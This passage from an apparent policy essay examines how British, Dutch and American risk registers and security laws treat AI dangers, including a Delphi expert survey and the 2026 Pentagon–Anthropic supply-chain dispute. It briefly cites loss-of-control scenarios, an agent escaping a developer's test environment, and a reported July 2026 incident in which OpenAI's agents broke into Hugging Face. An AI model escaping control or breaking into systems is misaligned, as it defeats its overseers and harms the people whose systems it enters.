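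This is a sensible way to treat a technology with so many uses, but the matrix can easily hide AI's effect on a risk. Suppose AI doubles the chance of a cyberattack from 6% to 12%. The likelihood score stays at 4 because both figures fall in the same band, so a planner who looks only at the matrix sees no change. A doubling from 4% to 8% would raise the score from 3 to 4.

The pathogen case fits existing entries, since planners already prepare for pandemics and large biological attacks. Accidental release from a laboratory also has an entry, though it scored only 2 for impact and 1 for likelihood in 2025. None of these entries requires officials to estimate how much AI helps the people making the pathogen. Officials could include that estimate in the likelihood of an attack, but the public version would not show whether they had.

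The unauthorized agent case also partly fits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new entries for cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems each have a 5–25% likelihood and a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths. These entries assume an attacker, but the entry for a large digital outage does not. A planner could use that entry for an outage caused by an agent, but its scores range from moderate to catastrophic impact and from 1% to over 25% likelihood, which is too wide to help much in deciding how urgently to prepare.

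In February 2026 a questioner in Parliament asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament, security minister Dan Jarvis replied that officials keep the register under review so that it contains the best scenarios for emergency planning, and pointed to the technology department's separate AI register. His answer makes some sense, because a county emergency planner could do very little about a system that escapes its developer's control. But a separate register makes it harder to compare loss of control with a pandemic or a power failure, and such comparisons are the main purpose of a national register. Gradual displacement is not an emergency, so its closest match is the AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis.

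### Why a larger catastrophe can rank lower

The matrix also works less well for the largest dangers. In one invented comparison, an influenza outbreak that would kill 100,000 people in Britain has a 10% chance of happening within five years, and an engineered virus that would kill 30 million has a 0.1% chance.

influenza: 100,000 × 0.10 = 10,000 expected deaths

engineered virus: 30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 expected deaths

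Influenza ranks higher on the matrix than the engineered virus, even though the virus has three times as many expected deaths. Both score 5 for impact, because the 2025 scale gives that score to anything above 1,000 deaths. Influenza ranks higher because it scores 4 for likelihood, while the virus scores 1.

The scale for deaths stops too early. Up to that point, the matrix works quite well. Each step up multiplies the likelihood or the number of deaths by about five, so adding the two scores gives a rough ranking by expected deaths. If officials continued the scale for deaths in this pattern, a score of 6 would start at 5,000 deaths, 7 at 25,000 and 11 at about 16 million. Influenza would then score 7 + 4 = 11 and the engineered virus 11 + 1 = 12, which correctly ranks the virus higher.

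The likelihood scale has a similar problem at the bottom, where a 0.1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1. Officials would therefore have to extend both scales, because extending only the one for deaths would exaggerate every far-fetched catastrophe.

But officials can reasonably defend not ranking risks by expected deaths, because nobody can measure a 0.1% chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance of the engineered virus were 0.01%, it would cause 3,000 expected deaths and rank below influenza. If it were 1%, the figure would be 300,000. The ranking would therefore depend heavily on the numbers experts know least about. That is a good reason to treat it with caution, but not to give 1,001 deaths and 30 million the same impact score, since officials can usually tell which they are dealing with.

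### The Dutch method

The Dutch government starts by naming six interests it wants to protect: the country's territory, people's physical safety, the economy, the environment, social and political stability, and the international legal order. This is close to what Baldwin asked of anyone who talks about security. A network of research institutes then writes scenarios and scores each one against criteria for these interests, such as deaths for physical safety and damage to democratic institutions for social and political stability. The analysts combine the scores into an overall impact and plot it against likelihood, much as the British do.

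The British method has no separate dimension for democracy. Its "security" dimension covers the police, the armed forces, the border and the criminal courts, and its "behavioural" dimension covers public outrage and changes in how people act. If people slowly lost their influence over the government but nobody rioted and the hospitals stayed open, British officials might find very little to score, while Dutch analysts would at least have a criterion for it.

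They would still need a scenario with an estimated likelihood, and gradual displacement doesn't offer an obvious one. Somebody also has to decide how much damage to democracy counts as much as a thousand deaths. The British have to make similar trade-offs between their dimensions, but the Dutch method makes the choice easier to see and argue about. Its highest class for deaths also has no upper limit, so the problem with very large catastrophes remains.

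### How 272 experts scored AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to score 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. An Australian bank funded the study.

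For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an equally grave harm to something like democracy or human rights. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies took no further precautions. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power.

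The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimates fell for every risk. Those for dangerous capabilities and weapons both fell to 12%, and the one for AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend fell to 9%. Estimates for five risks, including inequality and unemployment, stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

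On the British matrix, a chance of 5–25% scores 4. All 24 risks would therefore have the same likelihood score as a pandemic, even with the extra precautions. If the full harm fell on Britain, they would have the same impact score too, and the matrix would not help a minister decide which to tackle first. However, the study counted harm worldwide, while British officials mainly count harm at home. Britain's share of a $100 billion loss might be only a few billion pounds, which would score 4 for impact instead of 5.

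The decimal points make these estimates look much more precise than they are. The definition of catastrophe includes both a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion, which is much easier to imagine by 2030. So when the experts estimated a 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false or misleading information, they didn't necessarily mean a 12.8% chance that it would kill a million people. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. They acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

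The choice of experts probably raised the estimates. Some volunteered through a public form, and people who worry about AI are more likely to do that. Experts also rated only the risks they specialized in, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Earlier research found that specialists tend to give much higher chances of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but their threshold was 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the two sets of figures may disagree less than they seem to.

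Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes from the 18 risks are probably linked, so it would also be a mistake to combine their probabilities as if they were independent. A single capable AI system could help with weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, for instance, so the same failure might appear under several headings. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this figure.

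The study is more useful for comparisons. The same people applied the same definitions to both futures, and they expected precautions to help with all 24 risks. This is some evidence that specialists think these dangers can be reduced, though each expert had to imagine what the precautions would be. The exact ranking is less reliable, because the top three risks have the same average severity to two decimal places. An official could reasonably cite the study to justify writing an AI scenario for the national register, but shouldn't copy a likelihood from it.

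### Do registers leave out the worst dangers?

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a House of Lords committee, criticized the British system for paying too little attention to unlikely but disastrous risks and for being too secretive for outsiders to correct. The government has since published more about its method and appointed independent chairs to the expert panels, but the highest category for deaths in the 2025 register was still "over 1,000".

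The usual argument for leaving out extreme scenarios is that emergency planners need plausible ones. A hospital manager can work out how many staff she would have if half the population fell ill, but can do nothing useful with a scenario in which everybody dies. The Cabinet Office wrote in the 2020 edition that no assessment could identify every risk and that the register was not a prediction. This is a fair defence of a document that tells people how to respond to an emergency, but a weaker one of the classified assessment behind it, because ministers also need to know which disasters to prevent. For loss of control of AI, nearly all the useful work comes beforehand, such as testing models and deciding which ones companies may release.

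In a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*, New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson criticized national risk assessments more broadly. They used a sample set of risks to show how much a ranking depends on assumptions that governments seldom explain, such as the choice of scenario and how heavily to discount future harm. They also found that national registers omit almost all the largest dangers, those that could kill much of humanity. They estimated that these dangers matter far more than their absence from registers suggests, even under deliberately cautious assumptions that count only people alive at the time and discount harm in later years.

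These calculations also need probabilities, so Boyd and Wilson face the same difficulty as anyone who tries to rank an engineered virus. But officials don't avoid the difficulty by leaving a danger out of the register, because in practice they are then treating its expected harm as zero, which is probably a worse estimate.

Governments reply that they don't need to list every cause if they prepare for the consequences that many disasters share, which is also the reasoning behind the EU's preparedness strategy. British officials plan for mass casualties, contaminated areas and the loss of essential services whatever the cause, and they keep national stockpiles and expert teams ready. They chose the register's entries to represent a range of dangers, not to list every one.

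Covid-19 supported this argument only in part. Before 2023, the pandemic scenario assumed a disease like influenza, and officials expected a plan for influenza to overlap considerably with plans for other airborne diseases. Some of it did, but the public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials now use a more general scenario and consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. Influenza and Covid-19 shared only some consequences, even though a coronavirus is far more like influenza than an uncontrolled AI system would be like any emergency on the register.

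Planning for common consequences also assumes that responders can trust their own equipment. After a flood, the police can use any computers and radios that still work. If a capable AI system were operating uncontrolled in their networks, responders could not be sure that messages came from colleagues or that a repaired system would stay repaired. Planners could prepare with paper records, separate radios and practice working without the usual networks, but they would first need a scenario that required these measures.

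## How the time window hides slow and delayed harms

Every likelihood on the British matrix is the chance that a harm will occur within a certain time window, which officials choose before they estimate anything. The choice of window can matter as much as the estimate, because a small but growing danger may look negligible over two years and alarming over ten.

The window depends on when a harm begins rather than how quickly it unfolds, which is what Ullman meant by a "brief span of time". An engineered virus that could kill thousands of people within weeks would still fall outside a two-year window if nobody is likely to be able to make it for another six years.

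### From one year to thirty

The U.S. Intelligence Community's threat assessment covers threats "primarily during the next year", and includes some of them because attention now may prevent something worse later. The agencies don't apply the limit strictly. Liberty Nation News (2026) quotes their estimate that the missile threat will grow from more than 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035. Missiles need factories and test flights, which satellites can photograph, so analysts have evidence for a nine-year projection. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, but the images don't show what the AI model inside can do.

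British officials look two years ahead for malicious risks and five years ahead for all others because malicious threats "can change much more quickly", according to the UK government's guide to the 2026 register. A terrorist group can form or collapse within months, so an estimate of what terrorists will want in five years would be mostly guesswork. The pattern of river floods, by contrast, shifts over decades.

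This is a good reason to update the scores for malicious risks often. It is a weaker reason to assess them over a shorter period, since the risk of AI accidents can change quickly too. The UK government's analysis of long-term risks, citing a 2023 review, says that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. At that rate, it would grow at least 64-fold in two years. The government would still assess the risk of an accident involving such models over five years, because the accident would be unintended.

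Congress chose a much longer period in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next thirty years (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, 2024).

### A danger that doubles every year

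In an invented example, an AI disaster has a 0.05% chance of happening this year, and the chance doubles every year as systems become more capable. To find the chance that it happens at least once within a window, multiply together the chances of getting through each year safely, then subtract the result from 1. Over two years:

1 − (0.9995 × 0.999) = 0.0015, or 0.15%

The table compares this danger with two others that start at the same level, one that stays constant and one that doubles every two years. The numbers in brackets are the scores each figure would get on the British likelihood scale, although British officials don't use that scale for periods of one or ten years.

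| Window | Stays at 0.05% a year | Doubles every two years | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05% (1) | 0.05% (1) | 0.05% (1) |
| 2 years | 0.10% (1) | 0.12% (1) | 0.15% (1) |
| 5 years | 0.25% (2) | 0.56% (2) | 1.5% (3) |
| 10 years | 0.50% (2) | 3.7% (3) | 43% (5) |

The fastest-growing danger can get the lowest score or the highest, depending only on how far ahead officials look. Under the British rules, it would score 1 if officials classed it as malicious and 3 if they classed it as an accident. The unauthorized agent case could be classed either way, and the choice could move its score by two bands.

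If a danger is equally likely every year, assessing it over five years instead of two can move it by at most one likelihood band. Its chance over five years is at most two and a half times its chance over two, and the upper limit of each band is about five times that of the band below.

Officials revise the register, so they would eventually notice a growing danger. If they rescored this risk every year, it would first score 4 at the start of the third year when classed as an accident, but not until the start of the seventh when classed as malicious. The chance of disaster in the seventh year alone would be 3.2%. The four-year delay would matter little if a government could arrange protection in six months, but a great deal if that took five years.

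### The British track for slow dangers

A five-year window suits floods better than climate change, so British officials set up a second process for slow dangers. The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis, published in July 2025, lists 26 risks under seven themes, from antimicrobial resistance to reliance on global supply chains, but has entries for only 25. Officials were still reviewing the other, the use of end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company carrying a message from reading it.

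The entries have no likelihood scores. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which worked on the analysis together, argue that assessments based on probability work less well for systemic and enduring risks. This is reasonable, because nobody can usefully estimate the chance that climate change will happen within five years when it is already happening. Gradual displacement may already be happening too.

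Officials gathered evidence on each risk instead of scoring it, and had academics and other departments challenge that evidence. They used government scenarios and workshops to imagine how each risk might develop. They also mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

Businesses and other organizations can try a version of this. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. In the official example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, and companies cannot hire enough people to defend their computers. The group then works out the consequences after two to three years, three to five years, and five to twenty years, and chooses three measures to work on first.

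The instructions warn groups against concentrating on utopias or dystopias, since the future will probably mix good and bad, as the present does. This is sensible advice for most of the 26 risks, but it would tend to steer a group away from loss of control, which is clearly dystopian. Officials also tell groups not to reject ideas as too improbable, so a persistent participant could still raise it.

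In the four pages on AI, officials discuss biased decisions, corrupted training data, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, lost jobs and a possible arms race between countries. The pathogen case appears briefly in a diagram that links AI to biological weapons design. Officials do not mention loss of control, although they say that they are focusing on the most capable models and that progress may outpace safety measures.

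Gradual displacement appears only in pieces. In the AI entry, officials note that automation could reduce income tax receipts because fewer people would have jobs. In a separate entry on large technology companies, they suggest that a few dominant firms might threaten to relocate unless governments offer low taxes and less regulation, which could weaken government control. Together, these points come close to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that a state that no longer depends on its citizens' work will listen to them less. Officials do not make the connection, but a group that happened to pick both risks for the exercise might.

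Because the analysis dropped the scores, a minister can't use it to judge whether AI deserves more attention than plant pests, which have their own entry. Officials call the analysis a snapshot and plan to publish a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. In July 2026, a year after the first edition, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and nothing in the AI entry would have led a reader to expect that.

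### Is AI a chronic risk?

The chronic label has practical consequences. In his answer of 25 February 2026, security minister Dan Jarvis made no commitment to put loss-of-control scenarios in the next register. According to Parallel Parliament, he pointed to the technology department's AI register and said that the 2025 national register had called AI a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it. But that analysis doesn't mention loss of control.

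The UK government defines chronic risks as continuous, long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, and gives the "evolving impact" of AI as an example. It defines acute risks as discrete, time-bound events that require a sudden emergency response.

Loss of control doesn't fit either definition well. If it were permanent, the emergency would never end, so it would not be time-bound. But it could also happen within days, after years in which systems became more capable and people gave them more to do. The week after Jarvis's answer, technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government was preparing for "very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security", according to Parallel Parliament.

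Officials can still reasonably call AI a chronic risk, as long as they also list the specific emergencies it could contribute to. They call climate change chronic too, but the register also has entries for heatwaves and floods, which emergency planners prepare for. The register covers AI's contribution to cyberattacks in a similar way. It has no entry for loss of control, so the duty on departments to consider AI's effect on listed emergencies doesn't cover that risk.

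### What RAND said about the next thirty years

A thirty-year window makes some steady dangers easier to take seriously. Willis and colleagues cite the mathematician Martin Hellman, who put the chance of nuclear war at around 1% a year. A government could easily put off dealing with a 1% risk, but if the yearly chance stayed the same, the chance of war over thirty years would be 26%. Hellman's range was 0.3% to 3% a year, which gives 9% to 60% over the same period.

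Willis and colleagues work for RAND, a research organization that runs a centre for the Department of Homeland Security. They assessed AI along with asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Their findings on AI date from 2024, before most of the incidents that now worry governments. They called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and said it depended partly on human decisions about safety and use. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. The risk appeared to be growing, but they could not say by how much.

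They considered a wide range of harms. AI could worsen the risks of nuclear war and pandemics, destabilize governments and economies, and possibly lead to "human disempowerment", which is close to both loss of control and gradual displacement. Neither loss of control nor gradual displacement had to be likely in the next year or two to be included.

The researchers also listed ways to reduce each risk. For AI, these included pausing development until safety protocols exist and keeping the ability to modify or roll back a system that goes wrong. Under response and recovery, they wrote that planning was "not applicable" because nobody knew how an AI catastrophe would happen or what it would leave behind. They did suggest responses to supervolcanoes, which erupt about once in 15,000 years. These included warnings, evacuations and the untested idea of containing the erupted material with tents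 in the stratosphere.

Governments that use a longer time window may notice a danger and still not know what to do about it. Willis and colleagues recommended that governments develop plans once they have adequate evidence, and pay for research to reduce the uncertainty. That works for asteroids, which astronomers can track for years. With AI, adequate evidence might not arrive until after the disaster. They also recommended adapting planning to uncertainties that nobody can resolve, which suits AI better.

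Later work has focused more on remedies. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes how RAND consulted 24 American experts to find the most promising ways to make such a catastrophe less likely. The closest recent official work is probably the Super Intelligence Force's 120-day study, though its three headings don't indicate how many years ahead it will cover.

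### The end of Global Trends

American intelligence agencies used to look much further ahead than one year. Starting in 1997, they published *Global Trends* every four or five years, with each edition covering the next fifteen to twenty years. QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a critical commentary, credits earlier editions with identifying the possibility of a global pandemic.

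ODNI (2025) announced a large reorganization on 20 August 2025. As part of it, Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, and scrapped the edition the group had already drafted.

In its *Fact Sheet* on the changes, ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and letting people use it to push a partisan agenda. ODNI said the draft violated professional standards of analysis, but gave no example. It also said the agenda behind the draft "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". This is an odd complaint about a forecast, because a president's priorities may last only four years, and analysts writing about the 2040s should be free to describe a world in which those priorities turned out to be mistaken.

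According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials gave *The New York Times* another explanation. They said the report's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, denied that the report had ever pursued a political agenda and said the country might be unprepared for threats like climate change without it.

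Reviving the report could be difficult because a president who wanted it back would first have to hire a new team. Staff need months to prepare it, and they usually published it early in a new administration. ODNI listed the savings from cutting four other bodies but gave no figure for closing the one that prepared the report.

Gabbard also directed the agencies' advanced research organization to invest in near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". The agencies had now cut back both on describing distant dangers and on research that might help with them, though some long-term concepts do prove irrelevant and nobody can reliably predict which ones will.

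### Two clocks at Los Alamos

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, argue that AI disrupts long-term defence planning. They write that planners have relied on a country developing its defences at the same pace as advances in science and technology, which determine what its adversaries can do.

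Nuclear weapons programs move slowly. The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. These timelines are workable if planners can roughly foresee the technology a submarine will face in 2060.

Generous and colleagues argue that the second clock has sped up by comparing recent AI advances with what an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 would have predicted. Between 1994 and 2016, researchers raised their accuracy in predicting the structures of the most complex proteins from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, they would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold achieved in 2020. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, a gain that faster chips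 alone would not have delivered until 2045.

These examples are striking but somewhat selective. Generous and colleagues chose fields where AI had already succeeded, and an analyst who picked fields at random would have found many with no such jump. The weather example compares a new method with the growth in chip speed, but researchers often find better methods without AI. Generous and colleagues also want the government to build a large AI facility for laboratories like theirs. But their argument doesn't depend on every field speeding up, because one unexpected advance in finding submarines could make a whole fleet vulnerable for decades.

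They write that there is "almost no ability to forecast" which breakthroughs AI will produce, and that governments have long been reluctant to spend money on threats that may never materialize. For a rogue AI outside human control, they recommend monitoring, dedicated teams and resources put in place beforehand, since no one can know when they will be needed.

### The case for short windows

If nobody can forecast AI breakthroughs, a ten-year estimate may not be very useful. In the invented example, if the danger doubles every two years instead of every year, its two-year chance barely changes, from 0.15% to 0.12%, but its ten-year chance falls from 43% to 3.7%. Officials who misjudged the growth rate would still have a usable two-year estimate, but their ten-year estimate would be off by a factor of more than ten.

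Budgets also favour short windows, because ministers have to decide what to fund this year and can usually deal with a flood expected next winter before a danger expected in fifteen years. Waiting can save money, because engineers may find cheaper protection or the danger may go away, as Britain's exposure to a loss of Russian gas largely did. Long windows also include so many possible dangers that officials may struggle to choose between them.

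These are good reasons to keep a short window for choosing what to guard against this year. But when a government decides which protections to start building now, the window should be at least as long as those protections take to prepare, whether the danger comes from terrorists or faulty software. Two years may be enough to introduce a new rule on screening DNA orders, but not to train hospitals and power companies to work without networks they can no longer trust.

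Assessors can use a longer window without estimating a precise ten-year probability. Willis and colleagues also considered whether the risk from each of their six hazards was likely to change over the next decade. British officials could do the same and keep their two-year and five-year scores. The danger in the invented example would still score 1 as a malicious risk, but an upward arrow beside the score would show planners that the risk was likely to grow.

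## When a finding of threat triggers legal powers

A score on a register does not oblige anyone to act. Before officials can block a sale, forbid an export or exclude a supplier, they must make the finding that the legislature requires for that power. Most of these findings must involve a foreigner or an enemy. In 2026, two American courts had to decide whether officials could use such a power against an American company that had refused to change a contract.

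### Foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Its rule on assessing risk, 31 CFR 800.102, writes the formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence into law. It defines threat as "a function of the intent and capability of a foreign person" to impair national security. The vulnerability lies in the American business, and the consequence is the harm that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited that vulnerability. The committee also needs credible evidence of the risk.

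Suppose a company that makes synthetic DNA is for sale, and it barely checks who its customers are. If a fund controlled by a hostile government bids for the company, the committee can count the poor checks as a vulnerability and ask the president to stop the sale. The committee has no authority over a bid from an American fund, even though the checks are just as poor. A group like the one in the pathogen case could keep ordering from the company whichever fund bids. Similarly, the committee can act on an AI developer's failure to control its agents only if a foreign buyer is involved.

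Congress barred courts from reviewing a president's decision to block a purchase, but courts can review how he reached it. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company respond. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists the Ralls decision among its main precedents.

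Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers a similar power but does not define "national security". Ministers can examine a deal if they reasonably suspect that it creates a risk to national security. To block it, they must find it more likely than not that the risk exists, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI and synthetic biology, many buyers must notify the government before completing a deal.

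The British Act doesn't require the buyer to be foreign or hostile. A minister could therefore examine a careless British company's purchase of an AI developer, whereas the American committee could not examine a purchase by an American company. The Act also covers some transfers of assets, and in July 2022 a minister used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision technology to a Chinese company. But the Act applies only when someone acquires something, so a minister can't use it to stop a developer from building a dangerous system on its own.

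Leaving "national security" undefined lets ministers respond to dangers that nobody foresaw in 2021. It also makes it hard for a company to argue that a danger isn't a security matter, so a challenge has to focus on evidence, procedure and proportionality.

### Technologies that foreigners may not have

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to set up a process for identifying emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would stop it spreading, and they must give the public a chance to comment. The Commerce Department must then require a licence to export an identified technology to, at minimum, countries under an American embargo, including China, which is under an arms embargo.

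None of these criteria concerns intent, so an AI model that could teach a novice to make a pathogen might qualify because of what it can do, even if officials had not yet identified any group that wanted to use it that way. The restriction, however, applies only to foreigners. Showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California can require a licence that is not needed for an American colleague.

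Export controls do little when the danger starts at home, as the unauthorized agent case shows. A company could obey every export rule and still lose track of an agent in its own test environment. The controls might usefully delay a foreign company that would have made the same mistake, but Congress was thinking of rivals who wanted to acquire a technology, not developers who failed to contain it.

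From 12 to 30 June 2026, foreigners had only restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export control suits such a restriction better than the other American powers because it depends on who receives a technology, not on whether its maker has done anything wrong. Eighteen days would be too short for the public process in section 1758, but the Commerce Department can act faster under its wider export rules, for example by notifying a single company in writing that it needs a licence, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. In the pathogen case, cutting off foreigners could hinder a foreign group, but a group in Boston would keep its access.

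### Emergencies from abroad

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president freeze foreign property and forbid dealings with foreigners. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States.

This test requires no hostile intent either. If a capable agent escaped from a laboratory in Shenzhen and shut down American hospitals, a president could plausibly declare an emergency under this act. He could not do so if the agent had escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco, even if it did the same harm.

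Gradual displacement would fit the act poorly, even though the act mentions the economy, because American companies, customers and officials would be responsible for most of it in the United States. It would also be odd to call something that takes decades "unusual and extraordinary", although presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

President Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for AI in August 2023. He declared an emergency over the efforts of "countries of concern" to develop sensitive technologies for military use, and described China's progress as the danger. He ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum computing.

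Judges seldom question whether an emergency is real, but they sometimes limit what a president can do about it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" imports under the 1977 act did not include imposing tariffs. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, note that three justices applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize actions of great economic or political importance, and saw no exception for emergency or national security laws.

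### Suppliers who might sabotage their products

Two other statutes let officials exclude a supplier from government contracts. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that a global computer industry had left the military open to attack through the products it bought. The statute applies to the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it.

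The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018. It refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and uses the phrase "otherwise manipulate" a product instead of subvert it.

Under both statutes, officials must find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The 2018 law normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond, with an exception for urgent cases. Section 3252 allows officials to act without hearing from the supplier.

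Officials had hardly used these powers before 2026. Endrias and Rozenshtein found one publicly reported case, a September 2025 order that covered only intelligence contracts and was issued against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. No court had interpreted either statute, and the government was not known to have designated any American company.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

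The most detailed account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the contract terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

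In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to deal with. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

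On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a social media post that called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that Amazon and Google, which supply the computing power Anthropic runs on, are large Pentagon contractors. They also noted that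 Congress had to pass a law when the government wanted comparable restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei.

Hegseth signed formal designations under both statutes on 3 March. They were based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon technologist who later joined the Super Intelligence Force. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft.

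### Two courts in the spring

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges to the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Lin heard the other case in San Francisco and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which stopped the government from enforcing the section 3252 designation and the two social media announcements while the case continued. In her opinion, quoted in Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*, she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company "a potential adversary and saboteur" for disagreeing with it.

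The order was narrower than that language suggests. Lin (2026) did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and left it free to move to other AI suppliers by lawful means. The government had also retreated from Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, and that the designation would not stop them from using it to write software for a military system.

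On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom," the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The United States was then at war with Iran.

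The judges were deciding only whether to keep the designation in force until they could hear the case properly, which they agreed to do quickly. Still, their comparison favoured the government from the start, because a company's losses will nearly always look small beside a war. They could have described the harm to the government more modestly, as having to use one supplier's software for a few more months, when the Pentagon was already planning to use Claude for up to six months.

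### The ruling of 27 August

Lin decided the San Francisco case on 27 August, by which time the government had to produce the evidence behind its decision. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it could not see, change or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon had installed it. An installed model also doesn't change by itself. By then the government had backed away from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

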